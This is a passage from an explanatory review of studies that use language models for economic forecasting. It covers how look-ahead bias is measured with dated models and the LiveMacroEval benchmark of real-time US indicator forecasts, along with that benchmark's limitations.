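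Researchers can also use dated models to estimate how much look-ahead bias inflates a result. In *DatedGPT* (2026), a simulated trading strategy earned an average return of 0.283% with models that could not have been trained on the outcomes and 0.330%, about a sixth more, with models that could have. Most of the apparent skill on this task therefore did not come from look-ahead bias. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that when a dated model works from retrieved documents, the program that selects them is often a language model too and needs the same cutoff.

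A third approach is to let a current model search the web and record its forecasts before the official figure comes out. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* with a benchmark called LiveMacroEval. Four models estimated 16 US indicators every hour until each was released, for periods from November 2025 to March 2026. The team weighted errors by how strongly the stock market usually reacts to each indicator. GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists, and the other three did somewhat worse. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall.

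These results are much better than those in *ChatMacro*. Both studies used real forecasts, so recalled outcomes can't explain the difference. It is probably because the models were newer and could search. GPT-5's estimate of inflation for March 2026 rose from about 2.7% to about 3% on 8 April, the day the Federal Reserve released minutes containing a warning about inflation and a report showed falling petrol stocks.

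LiveMacroEval covers only the United States, and it tests estimates made in the last weeks before a release, which are easier to make than forecasts a year ahead. Most indicators come out once a month and GDP once a quarter, so six months yield few results. AI companies may well replace the models before there are enough releases to judge them.
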